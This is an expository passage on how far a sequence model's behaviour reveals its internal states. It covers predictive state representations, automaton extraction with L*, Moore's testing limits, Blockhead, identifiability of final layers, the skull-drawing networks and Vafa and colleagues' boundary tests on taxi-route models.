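Language models assign probabilities to continuations, which allows a finer comparison. Two histories are now equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. Transitions are still well defined because, for any token a and any continuation w,

P(w | ua) = P(aw | u) / P(a | u).

If u and v are equivalent, both terms on the right are the same for v.

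The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a theory of random processes on this idea in 1989. Researchers in that tradition call the groups causal states. The name can mislead, because the groups are defined by probabilities alone, without any intervention on the process.

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, included actions. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction as the probability of those observations if someone carries out those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test:

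P(t | h) = fₜ(p(h)).

Here h is the history, p(h) is the list of current predictions, t is any test, and fₜ is a function that depends on the test but not on the history. The state is therefore a list of predictions that an outside observer could check.

Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, except that at either end it stays put half the time. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position and produces the observation 1 if it was already there. Every other observation is 0. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. That probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it approaches 0.2 after many.

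This probability can't serve as the state by itself, because it is 0.5 after either one float or two. A second test, to float and then reset, distinguishes the two cases, because it ends in a 1 with probability 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two. Littman and colleagues show that these two predictions are always enough to calculate the next pair. A fixed-length record of recent observations would not be enough, however long, because the last reset may have happened before the record began.

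The system has five hidden positions but infinitely many groups of equivalent histories, because every further float changes the predictions slightly. Counting groups therefore no longer gives the number of hidden states. Littman and colleagues get a finite number by requiring each fₜ to be linear, that is, a weighted sum of the predictions in the list. Their algorithm then finds five tests for this system. They prove that any system with finitely many hidden states needs no more tests than there are states in its smallest hidden-state model.

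The corresponding number for a table of histories and continuations is its rank, the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the walker's table has five different rows but a rank of four, because the row for having left the line is all zeros. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical theorem that a table has a finite rank d if and only if a weighted automaton with d states can compute its entries. A weighted automaton can be in several states at once, to different degrees, and can have negative weights. Its states need not correspond to situations anyone could name.

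Tables from real language models are close to low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, combined up to 10,000 histories with as many continuations, gave them to open models such as OLMo-7b, and recorded the log probabilities of likely next tokens. Low-rank tables approximated the results well, and about equally well for small and large tables, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of a small sample.

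In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model with low logit rank by querying its next-token log probabilities. They tried a simplified version on a small model trained on children's stories, and the resulting copy, of rank 4,000, wrote odd phrases such as "soundly looked down the newspaper". The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink in proportion to 1/d raised to some large power, where d is the rank, but in OLMo2-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, they found that it shrank only roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank, so a short list of numbers can summarise a history roughly but not exactly.

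### Angluin's L* algorithm

The full table of histories and continuations is infinite, so anyone learning an automaton has to choose which entries to fill in. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that two kinds of question are enough to learn any regular set exactly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence is valid. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly (a counterexample).

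Angluin's algorithm, L*, uses the two kinds of question to build up the table. The supplement to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, gives a version that runs as follows:

1. Start with the empty history as the only row and the empty continuation as the only column. Fill in the entry with a membership query.
2. Extend each history in the table by each possible symbol and find the row for the longer history. If that row differs from all the existing ones, add the longer history to the table as a new state. Repeat until no extension produces a new row.
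3. Build an automaton with one state for each different row. The rows of the extended histories show where each symbol leads.
4. Propose the automaton in an equivalence query. If it is correct, stop. Otherwise, use the counterexample to find a continuation that separates two histories that the table had treated as equivalent. Add it as a column and return to step 2.

Applied to the walker, with the shortest counterexample each time, L* can take four rounds:

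| Round | New column | States in the proposed automaton | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | on the line; off the line | RL |
| 2 | L | position 1; anywhere further right; off the line | RRRR |
| 3 | RR | position 1; position 2; position 3 or 4; off the line | RRRR |
| 4 | R | positions 1, 2, 3 and 4; off the line | none |

In the first round, the table records only that R is valid and L is not. The proposed automaton therefore always rejects L, but the counterexample RL shows that L is valid after R. In the second round, the automaton has an end on the left but none on the right, so it wrongly accepts RRRR. The algorithm finds that RR is valid after R but not after RR, which separates position 2 from position 3. Positions 3 and 4 still have the same row, so the third automaton also accepts RRRR. The column R separates them, and the last automaton is correct.

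### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues applied L* to trained recurrent networks that read a string and either accept or reject it. Membership queries are easy to answer, because the researcher gives the string to the network and reads the answer. Equivalence queries are hard, because nobody can check a network against an automaton on infinitely many strings. Testing random strings instead may take a long time to reveal a difference between two machines that mostly agree.

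Weiss and colleagues therefore used the network's internals to search for counterexamples. Their program divides the space of possible hidden states into regions, treats each region as a state, and explores this rough automaton alongside the one L* has proposed. It starts with a single region. When a region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, the program finds a continuation that separates them. It then gives the network the histories that led to the region, each followed by that continuation. If the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's on any of these inputs, that input is a counterexample. If not, the region was too large, and the program splits it.

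The internals only help to choose which strings to try. The network's output has to confirm each counterexample, so every state in the final automaton is based on an observed difference in behaviour. A researcher without access to the internals could in principle find the same strings, though the search might take a very long time.

The region search did much better than random strings on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Weiss and colleagues gave each method 400 seconds on two networks. The automata from the region search handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The automata from random strings handled depths of only two and three and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94%. No finite automaton can handle balanced brackets at every depth, so each counterexample mostly added one more level.

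For networks trained on languages that a small automaton can describe, the method often recovered the whole automaton. It extracted the correct one for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also recovered the target language exactly in 36 of the supplement's 54 experiments with random languages. It once stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly, because a proposed automaton can agree with the regions without agreeing with the network.

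The extractions also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the region search quickly found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample apart from the one the researchers had supplied, probably because random strings of letters and symbols seldom resemble an email address. But the extraction failed to produce a useful description of the network. The last automaton L* completed before time ran out had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

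### Extraction from transformers

The region search does not apply directly to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they do not pass a single hidden state from token to token. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, who treated transformers as black boxes, approximated their transitions between continuous states, and converted the result into finite automata.

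da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, a paper on work in progress, use only a network's decisions to accept or reject. Because no finite automaton can match brackets at every depth, their version of L* learns from trees, which represent the nesting directly, and turns the result into a grammar. It answers equivalence queries by random sampling. For the i-th query, the program draws

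n = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

random trees and looks for a disagreement. The probability of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such trees is then at most δ. If both are 0.05, the first query needs 74 trees.

da Silva and Yovine tested the method on a small transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. In one version, the learning algorithm counts all malformed strings as rejected without asking the network. This version recovered exactly the right grammar, which has two rules. When da Silva and Yovine gave the network the malformed strings that had come up along the way, it accepted them in 33 of 78 queries. In a second version, the algorithm learned from the network's answers to malformed strings too, and the network accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. The automaton grew from 2 states to 53.

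The correct grammar therefore came largely from the choice of questions. As a check, da Silva and Yovine applied the restricted version to an artificial target that accepts every string, and it returned a grammar with three rules. That grammar correctly describes how the target treats well-formed strings, but the target does not distinguish matched brackets from unmatched ones.

### Limits of finite testing

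Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would give the same results in those experiments but behave differently in another. For example, a machine could imitate the walker's line for the first thousand moves and then accept everything. It would need thousands of states because it has to count the moves, but no sequence of up to a thousand moves would distinguish it from the real line.

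A bound on the number of states removes the problem in principle. If two automata with at most n states each behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 symbols. Someone who knew that the walker's automaton had no more than five states could identify it by checking all 511 sequences of up to eight moves. But language models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁰ sequences of eight tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a tester without access to a model's internals has to query every possible input before declaring that the model always has some property.

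Angluin's result does not contradict Moore's, because L* relies on someone who can answer equivalence queries correctly. Random sampling gives a weaker answer. The formula da Silva and Yovine use limits the share of errors under the sampling distribution. That share can be tiny even when the errors affect exactly the inputs a user cares about. For example, testing on random strings would have given the email network an excellent result.

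Another of Moore's theorems is less of a problem for language models. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains, Moore found a machine in which any two states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. An input that separates one pair of states can merge another pair, which later inputs then can't separate. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by giving the model the same history repeatedly and trying a different continuation each time.

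Language models give every token some positive probability, so if any positive probability counted as "allowed", every sequence would be valid and there would be only one state. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a token as allowed only if its probability exceeds a threshold, and they check how much their results depend on the threshold. Suppose a network trained on walks gives L a probability of 0.005 at position 2 because the walkers in its training data seldom turned back there. With a threshold of 0.01, L is not allowed, so position 2 looks like the left end of the line. With a threshold of 0.001, L is allowed, but a few invalid moves might be too.

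Comparing the probabilities directly avoids the threshold but creates the opposite problem. A network might give R a probability of 0.973 after one route to position 1 and 0.971 after another. Compared exactly, these are two states, and almost every history becomes a state of its own. A researcher could treat probabilities within 0.01 of each other as equal, but then 0.970 would match 0.978 and 0.978 would match 0.986, while 0.970 would not match 0.986. Histories would no longer fall into separate groups, so the researcher would have to choose where to divide them.

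If the operator does not release probabilities, she has to estimate them from sampled answers. To distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.52 with reasonable confidence, she needs about 5,000 samples after each history. Long continuations require even more samples, because a sequence of ten moves with probability 0.5 each appears only about once in a thousand samples. L* does not allow for sampling errors. If a valid continuation does not appear in the samples and she records it as invalid, the table may gain a row that matches no real state, and L* will build an automaton with a state for that row.

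## What identical behaviour leaves open about the internals

The smallest automaton for a set of sequences shows which histories a system treats alike, but the system may not work like the automaton, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

### Stored games and stored conversations

A program can play back tic-tac-toe boards from a stored list, though Li and colleagues would not call such a program a model of the game. Play stops when someone wins, so there are only 549,946 possible sequences of moves, including the empty one, and they lead to 5,478 different positions. A second program might keep a board and update it after each move. The two programs give identical answers, but the first stores a separate entry for every sequence and never uses the fact that different orders of play can lead to the same position.

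The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour and store them in a machine, now known as "Blockhead" (Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*). When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that begin with all three lines. The judge would find the machine a good conversationalist, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

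An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even a game of 20 moves with 10 options at each move has 10²⁰ complete sequences, and a table with one bit for each would need 12.5 million terabytes. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about six million times too few. If such a network answers correctly throughout the game, it isn't reading the answers from a full table. Block replied that his machine only had to be possible in principle, since he was arguing about what intelligence is, but the size argument is still a good one for anyone trying to explain an actual network.

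A network can lack a full lookup table and still not track the state of the game. A rule based only on the last three moves needs just 1,000 entries, and a network could combine many such rules. If the combination fails on one sequence in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random sequences has a 90% chance of finding no error, even though the rules fail on 10¹⁵ sequences. A network could also store much of its training data. Yetman cites evidence that convolutional networks can memorise large sets of random data.

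New inputs are a better test for stored answers, because a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model did about as well (36%) when the researchers rotated the colour space, which changed the codes' names but kept the relations between colours. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. Stored pairs can't explain the result for the rotated colours, since the model's training data probably didn't include those pairs.

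Some critics of language models propose a looser kind of lookup that does extend to new inputs. Yetman's example is a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that the program already represents features of its input, so this is a version of the representational explanation rather than a rival to it. That seems right for letter pairs, but the program would probably translate "mitten" as *chaton* too, so it represents spelling rather than anything about cats.

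### Anderson's compensating process

In the 1970s, psychologists were debating whether people store mental images in a form resembling pictures or as sets of statements. John Anderson, a psychologist, argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that a theory with one format can match the predictions of a theory with the other if its processes compensate for the difference.

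Suppose a system encodes its input as an internal state (E), transforms that state (T) and decodes the result into a response (D). Let φ be any function that exchanges each state for a different one, without giving two states the same replacement. A second system can then use

E′ = φ∘E, T′ = φ∘T∘φ⁻¹, D′ = D∘φ⁻¹.

Its internal states are different, but D′∘T′∘E′ = D∘T∘E because each φ⁻¹ cancels the φ before it. For the walker on a line of four positions, one program might count her position from the left and subtract 1 when she moves left, while another might count from the right and add 1 for the same move. The two programs would give the same outputs for every sequence of moves.

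Both programs keep track of where she is. Because φ never maps two states to the same one, the second has as many states as the first and moves between them in the same pattern. Anderson's argument is therefore about the format of the states, whereas the tic-tac-toe list doesn't keep track of positions at all. Format still matters for Li and colleagues' definition, because a complicated enough φ could preserve all the information while making it unreadable to any linear probe.

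Even response times can fit more than one account of the internals. In a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object, and their response times rose linearly with the angle between the two views. This would be expected if they rotated a mental picture at a steady speed. But a program that stored the angle as a number and changed it one degree at a time could produce the same linear rise. There is reason to prefer the picture theory, because it predicts the linear rise, whereas the programmer chose the one-degree steps to fit it, but this doesn't show that the numerical account is false.

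Timing is even less helpful with a language model, because a transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token of its answer, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that reasons in writing may produce more tokens before it answers a hard question, which is a kind of response time, but those tokens are also just behaviour. A researcher can learn more from the number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the network can carry out before it produces a token, but she has to know the architecture to use that limit.

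Simplicity is a good reason to reject a table of 10²⁰ entries when a short program would give the same answers. It is a weaker guide to how a trained network works, because training rewards correct outputs, not short descriptions. Training may still produce simple mechanisms, depending on the network's inductive bias, which is the kind of function it tends to learn when many fit the data. Anderson thought physiological evidence could decide between the two formats where behaviour could not. The equivalent evidence for a language model is its activations, all of which a researcher with access to the network can record.

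### Equal outputs and the final layer

In a language model's final layer, φ is much more constrained. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give exactly the same probabilities, and the outputs are diverse enough, their final layers differ only by a linear transformation. This is an identifiability result, which concerns whether observations are enough to determine a hidden quantity, and up to what transformation.

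Most language models compute their output in the same way. The final layer turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) of n numbers. Each token y has its own vector g(y) of the same length. (These are not the f and g in Li and colleagues' definition.) The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results to get the score f(x)·g(y), and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

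p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σₜ exp(f(x)·g(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. Now suppose that a second model, with vectors f′(x) and g′(y), gives the same probabilities for every text. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and compare it with another token y. The sum is the same for both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other: log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
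2. The second model has the same probabilities, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. Choose n tokens besides y₀. Put the first model's n differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's into L′. The n equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.
4. If both matrices have inverses, f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

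The matrix A does not depend on x, so the same A works for every text. For example, suppose n = 2 and there are three tokens, with differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If a text has log ratios of 1.2 and 0.4, the first model's vector must be (1.2, 0.4) and the second's (0.6, −0.2). For a text with log ratios of −2 and 1, the vectors are (−2, 1) and (−1, 2). In both cases, if the first model's vector is (u, v), the second's is (u/2, v − u/2).

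The inverses exist only if the n differences are linearly independent, which is what "diverse enough" means. This requires at least n + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has far more than that, with n = 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If all the differences lay in a space with fewer than n dimensions, f(x) could vary in some directions without affecting the output, and two models with equal outputs could differ in any way in those directions.

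The theorem makes one definition based on internals, that a linear probe can read the information, testable from outside. If a linear probe can read the location of Anna's cup from the first model's final layer, another can read it from the second model's, because f(x) = A⁻¹f′(x). A researcher could also train a probe without the activations, using the log ratios in step 1, which are themselves a linear transformation of f(x). She would need accurate probabilities for n + 1 suitable tokens, which few operators release. A definition based on a single neuron doesn't carry over, because A mixes the neurons, so one model could have a sentiment neuron while the other had none.

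The same equations show that everything in the final layer can be recovered from the next-token probabilities. If the cup won't matter until three sentences later, its location may barely affect the next word, and the final layer may hold little trace of it. The record would then be in earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Swapping two neurons in an earlier layer, along with their connections, changes the activations but not the output. More generally, an earlier layer could apply one of Anderson's functions, linear or not, if the later layers can undo it.

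Roeder and colleagues ran four versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and looked for linear relationships between the models' activations. The relationships were much stronger between the models' final layers than between the three earlier layers they tried. The four models do not give equal probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result is what one would expect if the theorem held approximately.

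### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give almost the same probabilities while their final layers have no linear relationship. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is the average difference between the two models' log probabilities, weighted by the probability the first model gives each answer.

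In their construction, both models have the same set of answer vectors, all of length ρ, but the second model assigns them to different answers. The vector f′(x) for each input moves along with the vector of its likeliest answer, so the two models still agree on that answer. Both might classify a photograph as a cat, but the runner-up could be "dog" in one model and "spaceship" in the other. When ρ is small, the runner-up gets a noticeable share of the probability, and the models visibly disagree. When ρ is large, "cat" gets nearly all of it in both, and the disagreement is about answers that almost never occur. Nielsen and colleagues calculated the effect for several lengths:

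| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean correlation after the best linear match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Information about a language model's final layer is spread across all the log ratios between next-token probabilities, including those between very unlikely tokens. This makes the layer hard to study from outside, because usually only a few next tokens are plausible. A service that returns only the top few probabilities omits most of the ratios, and a researcher who has only sampled text will hardly ever see the unlikely tokens.

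Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance that gives weight to unlikely answers. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their final layers is at most 2nε, where n is the width of the layer and a dissimilarity of 0 means the layers match up to a suitable linear transformation. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which for the smallest GPT-2 (n = 768) requires ε to be less than about 0.00065.

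Their results for trained networks were less extreme than the construction. They trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. The mean correlation between the two representations was 0.55. The runs had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their output probabilities were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that similar performance is weak evidence of similar internals, but it is little guide to models whose probabilities nearly match. In a simpler artificial task, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. Roeder and colleagues had also found greater similarity in larger models and with more data. Training may therefore avoid the worst cases that the theorem allows, at least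 in the final layer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that draw pictures provide the most vivid evidence about the layers between input and output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and output its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces an image that shows the network's output for every input. A researcher can draw a similar image for each neuron inside it.

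One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues took an equivalent layered version of this network and replaced its weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the picture's colours, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

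Left-right symmetry appears early in the evolved network and persists through its layers. Only 24 of its neurons show a pattern that no earlier layer contained, and different ones correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and the picture does not become symmetric until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation, because it splits what should be one concept into separate pieces and mixes up concepts that should be independent. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation.

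The trained network might contain the same tidy features in a linear mixture, as two final layers with equal outputs would. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions of variation in the activations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. These results are good evidence against a linear mixture, though a more complicated φ could hide regular features from both tests. Even so, the random weight changes show that the two networks respond differently to the same kind of interference, regardless of how the activations are described. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the result as two representations that are equivalent under observation but disagree under intervention.

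The evidence for fractured representations in language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that it used different procedures for different objects, but six trials are too few to support so strong a claim. A single procedure for addition could also fail if the network read the numbers less reliably in sentences about animals. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it has one general procedure or just a better collection of special ones. As the skull shows, even correct answers on every input would not show which it has.

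Later work by Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, suggests that gradient descent does not always produce the disorder. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave it new random weights and trained it again. Many of its neurons then showed symmetric patterns, though training never recovered the original solution. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining the rest each time. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its features became more regular. Three standard methods of removing weights did not make the features more regular. The outcome also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed from picture to picture. To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight in turn and used a vision-language model to judge whether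 the picture still showed, say, a skull. A weight that barely affects the picture would also pass this test, so the score is an imperfect measure of organisation.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, changed the training objective instead in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026). They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first when its activations compressed well. Networks trained with and without this reward drew nearly identical butterflies, but the rewarded ones had much more regular neurons. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Without the reward, one run fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not trained on. Between those points, a test on the training problems would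 have found almost no change in the network's answers, although regular patterns were gradually forming in its activations. The method reduced the typical time needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12.

A difference in internals may also show up when a network learns something else. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests this by training networks alternately on different pictures, and reports that those with unified representations forget less. It also reports several controls for the possibility that the choice of pictures favours the evolved networks, since small changes to their weights can produce the targets. The paper predicts that both kinds of network will forget when the new picture is an unrelated shape such as an X. If the result holds up, the two skull networks would stop behaving identically once they were trained further.

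### Criteria for attributing a representation

Whether the trained network represents the skull's symmetry depends partly on what "represent" means. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R to represent a feature z, and illustrates them with a map of Toronto:

| Condition | What it requires | The map |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing R reduces uncertainty about z | Its lines correspond to the streets |
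| Exploitability | The system can use that information in its behaviour | A driver can navigate by it, not just soak up milk with it |
| Behaviour | Using the information enables robust behaviour related to z | She can find her way between any two points |
| Role | R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour | Her turns depend on the streets it shows |

Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H measures how unpredictable something is. If R is just as unpredictable when z is known, the mutual information is zero. Almost everything carries a little information about something else, so whether R represents z depends mostly on the other conditions. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the printer's stock, because the driver does nothing related to ink.

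Behaviour has to be robust to small changes in circumstances, but it need not be successful. A driver who always holds her map upside down will reliably get lost, even though she has a map. Yetman thinks that no behaviour is diagnostic of a representation, partly for this reason and partly because success can have more than one cause. A driver who reaches a school by a route she has never driven may have used a map. She may also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the neighbourhood. Yetman counts the colour experiment as good evidence against a lookup table, but relies on probes and interventions to establish that a representation is there.

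The problem with this account is that "robust" has no fixed threshold, as Yetman accepts. When the language model BERT was tested on whether a second sentence follows from a first, it tended to output yes if the second reused words from the first. By that rule, "the lawyer saw the doctor" follows from "the doctor saw the lawyer". The rule works on some common test sets but fails on test sets designed to expose it. Whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust therefore depends on whether someone wants to explain its scores on the common tests or its grasp of language in general. Interventions don't remove this dependence, because they show which information drives the behaviour but not how wide a range of situations should count.

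Having a representation may also fall short of what people mean when they say that a model knows something. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow knows nothing about animals, as Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* They accept for the sake of argument that language models have representations, and propose that what would make some of them beliefs is that they are defective if false. A model trained only to predict text might do best with a simplified and inaccurate world model, which would not be defective by the standard of that training. They think that later training which rewards truthful answers could turn some of the model's representations into beliefs. On this account, two models with identical answers and identical activations might differ in whether they have beliefs, because they were trained differently.

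Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view in *Real Patterns* (1991), arguing that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it can be described more briefly than by listing all the data. If treating a chess program as wanting to protect its queen predicts its moves reliably and simply, that is enough to attribute the goal to it, even if nothing inside the program corresponds to the goal piece by piece. On this view, Blockhead would have beliefs if anyone could build it. Defenders can accept this, or reply that no physical system could show such a pattern over so many conversations without a mechanism more compact than a lookup table.

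The skull networks are a harder case for Dennett's view, because both exist and both are small. They produce the same image, so their behaviour contains the same pattern, and the view gives no reason to say that only one represents the symmetry. A defender could also count how the networks behave after further training, and the patterns might then differ. Yetman's conditions instead require looking at the neurons to see whether a single state carries information about both halves of the face and helps to draw both.

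## Testing sequence models against a known set of states

In a board game or a street network, a researcher can work out the true state after any sequence of moves, and so can check whether a model treats two sequences alike exactly when they lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea and ran them on transformers trained on taxi routes and Othello games, and on language models solving small logic puzzles. Nearly all of these models had done well on simpler tests, but most did badly on the new ones.

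### Random moves in cumulative Connect-4

A common way to test a model of a game is to give it part of a game and check whether its most likely next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show how little this test can reveal. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has space, so the state is the number of disks in each column.

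A program that picks one of the seven columns at random and keeps no record of the board is still certain to make a legal move whenever no column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states.

Looking a few moves further ahead would hardly help. Any sequence of 500 moves is legal from both an empty board and a board with 500 disks in every column, even though these are different states. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them drops 501 disks into one column. A model that allowed exactly the legal moves after every history would have recovered the game, but a model can come within 1% of that standard on single moves without having learned any of the game's structure.

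### Boundary precision and recall

Vafa and colleagues look for continuations of any length that separate states. The boundary between states q₁ and q₂, written B(q₁, q₂), is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, where "shortest" means that the continuation stays valid from both states until its last move.

A model has boundaries too, between histories. It allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. Its boundary Bₘ(h₁, h₂) is the set of shortest continuations that it allows after h₁ but not after h₂. If h₁ leads to q₁ and h₂ leads to q₂, two scores compare the model's boundary with the true one:

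recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (A(h₁) \ A(h₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(h₁, h₂) ∩ (V(q₁) \ V(q₂))| / |Bₘ(h₁, h₂)|

Here A(h) is the set of continuations the model allows after history h, V(q) is the set of continuations valid from state q, and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of continuations separating the states that also separate the histories for the model. Precision is the share of continuations separating the histories for the model that also separate the states.

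The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports both scores. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. No continuation should distinguish them, so recall is undefined and any continuation in the model's boundary is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

A model has to do well on both the compression and distinction tests. The random Connect-4 program allows every continuation after every history, so its boundaries are always empty. This gives it perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0 for every pair of states.

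The walker who starts at position 1 on a line of four positions shows how the scores work for a less trivial model. Suppose a network keeps an exact count for the left end of the line, but for the right end uses a heuristic that allows R unless the last three moves were all R. This heuristic is correct for a walker who goes straight to position 4.

| Test | Histories | True boundary (up to five moves) | Network's boundary | Scores |
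|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | RRL and RLR, both at position 2 | empty | RRR | precision 0 |
| Distinction | RRL at position 2, RRR at position 4 | R, LRR, LRLRR | R | precision 1, recall ⅓ |

In the compression test, RRR takes the walker off the line after either history, RRL or RLR. The network wrongly allows it after RRL, because the L interrupts the run of Rs, but correctly rejects it after RLR. In the distinction test, the network correctly separates positions 2 and 4 by the single move R. It fails on LRR because the step left breaks the run of three Rs it relies on, so it allows the walker to leave the line from position 4.

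The test's result depends on the order in which the researcher compares the histories. If she looked for continuations that the network allows after RLR but not after RRL, she would find none, and the network would pass.

Real models allow too many continuations to list, so for the compression test Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations of one history from the model. They then check the probability the model gives each token when the same continuations follow the other history. If any token falls below the threshold, the pair fails. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the score is an upper bound.

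### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names an origin and a destination, then lists the turns between them as compass directions, such as N or SW. Each of the roughly 21 million states combines the current intersection with the destination.

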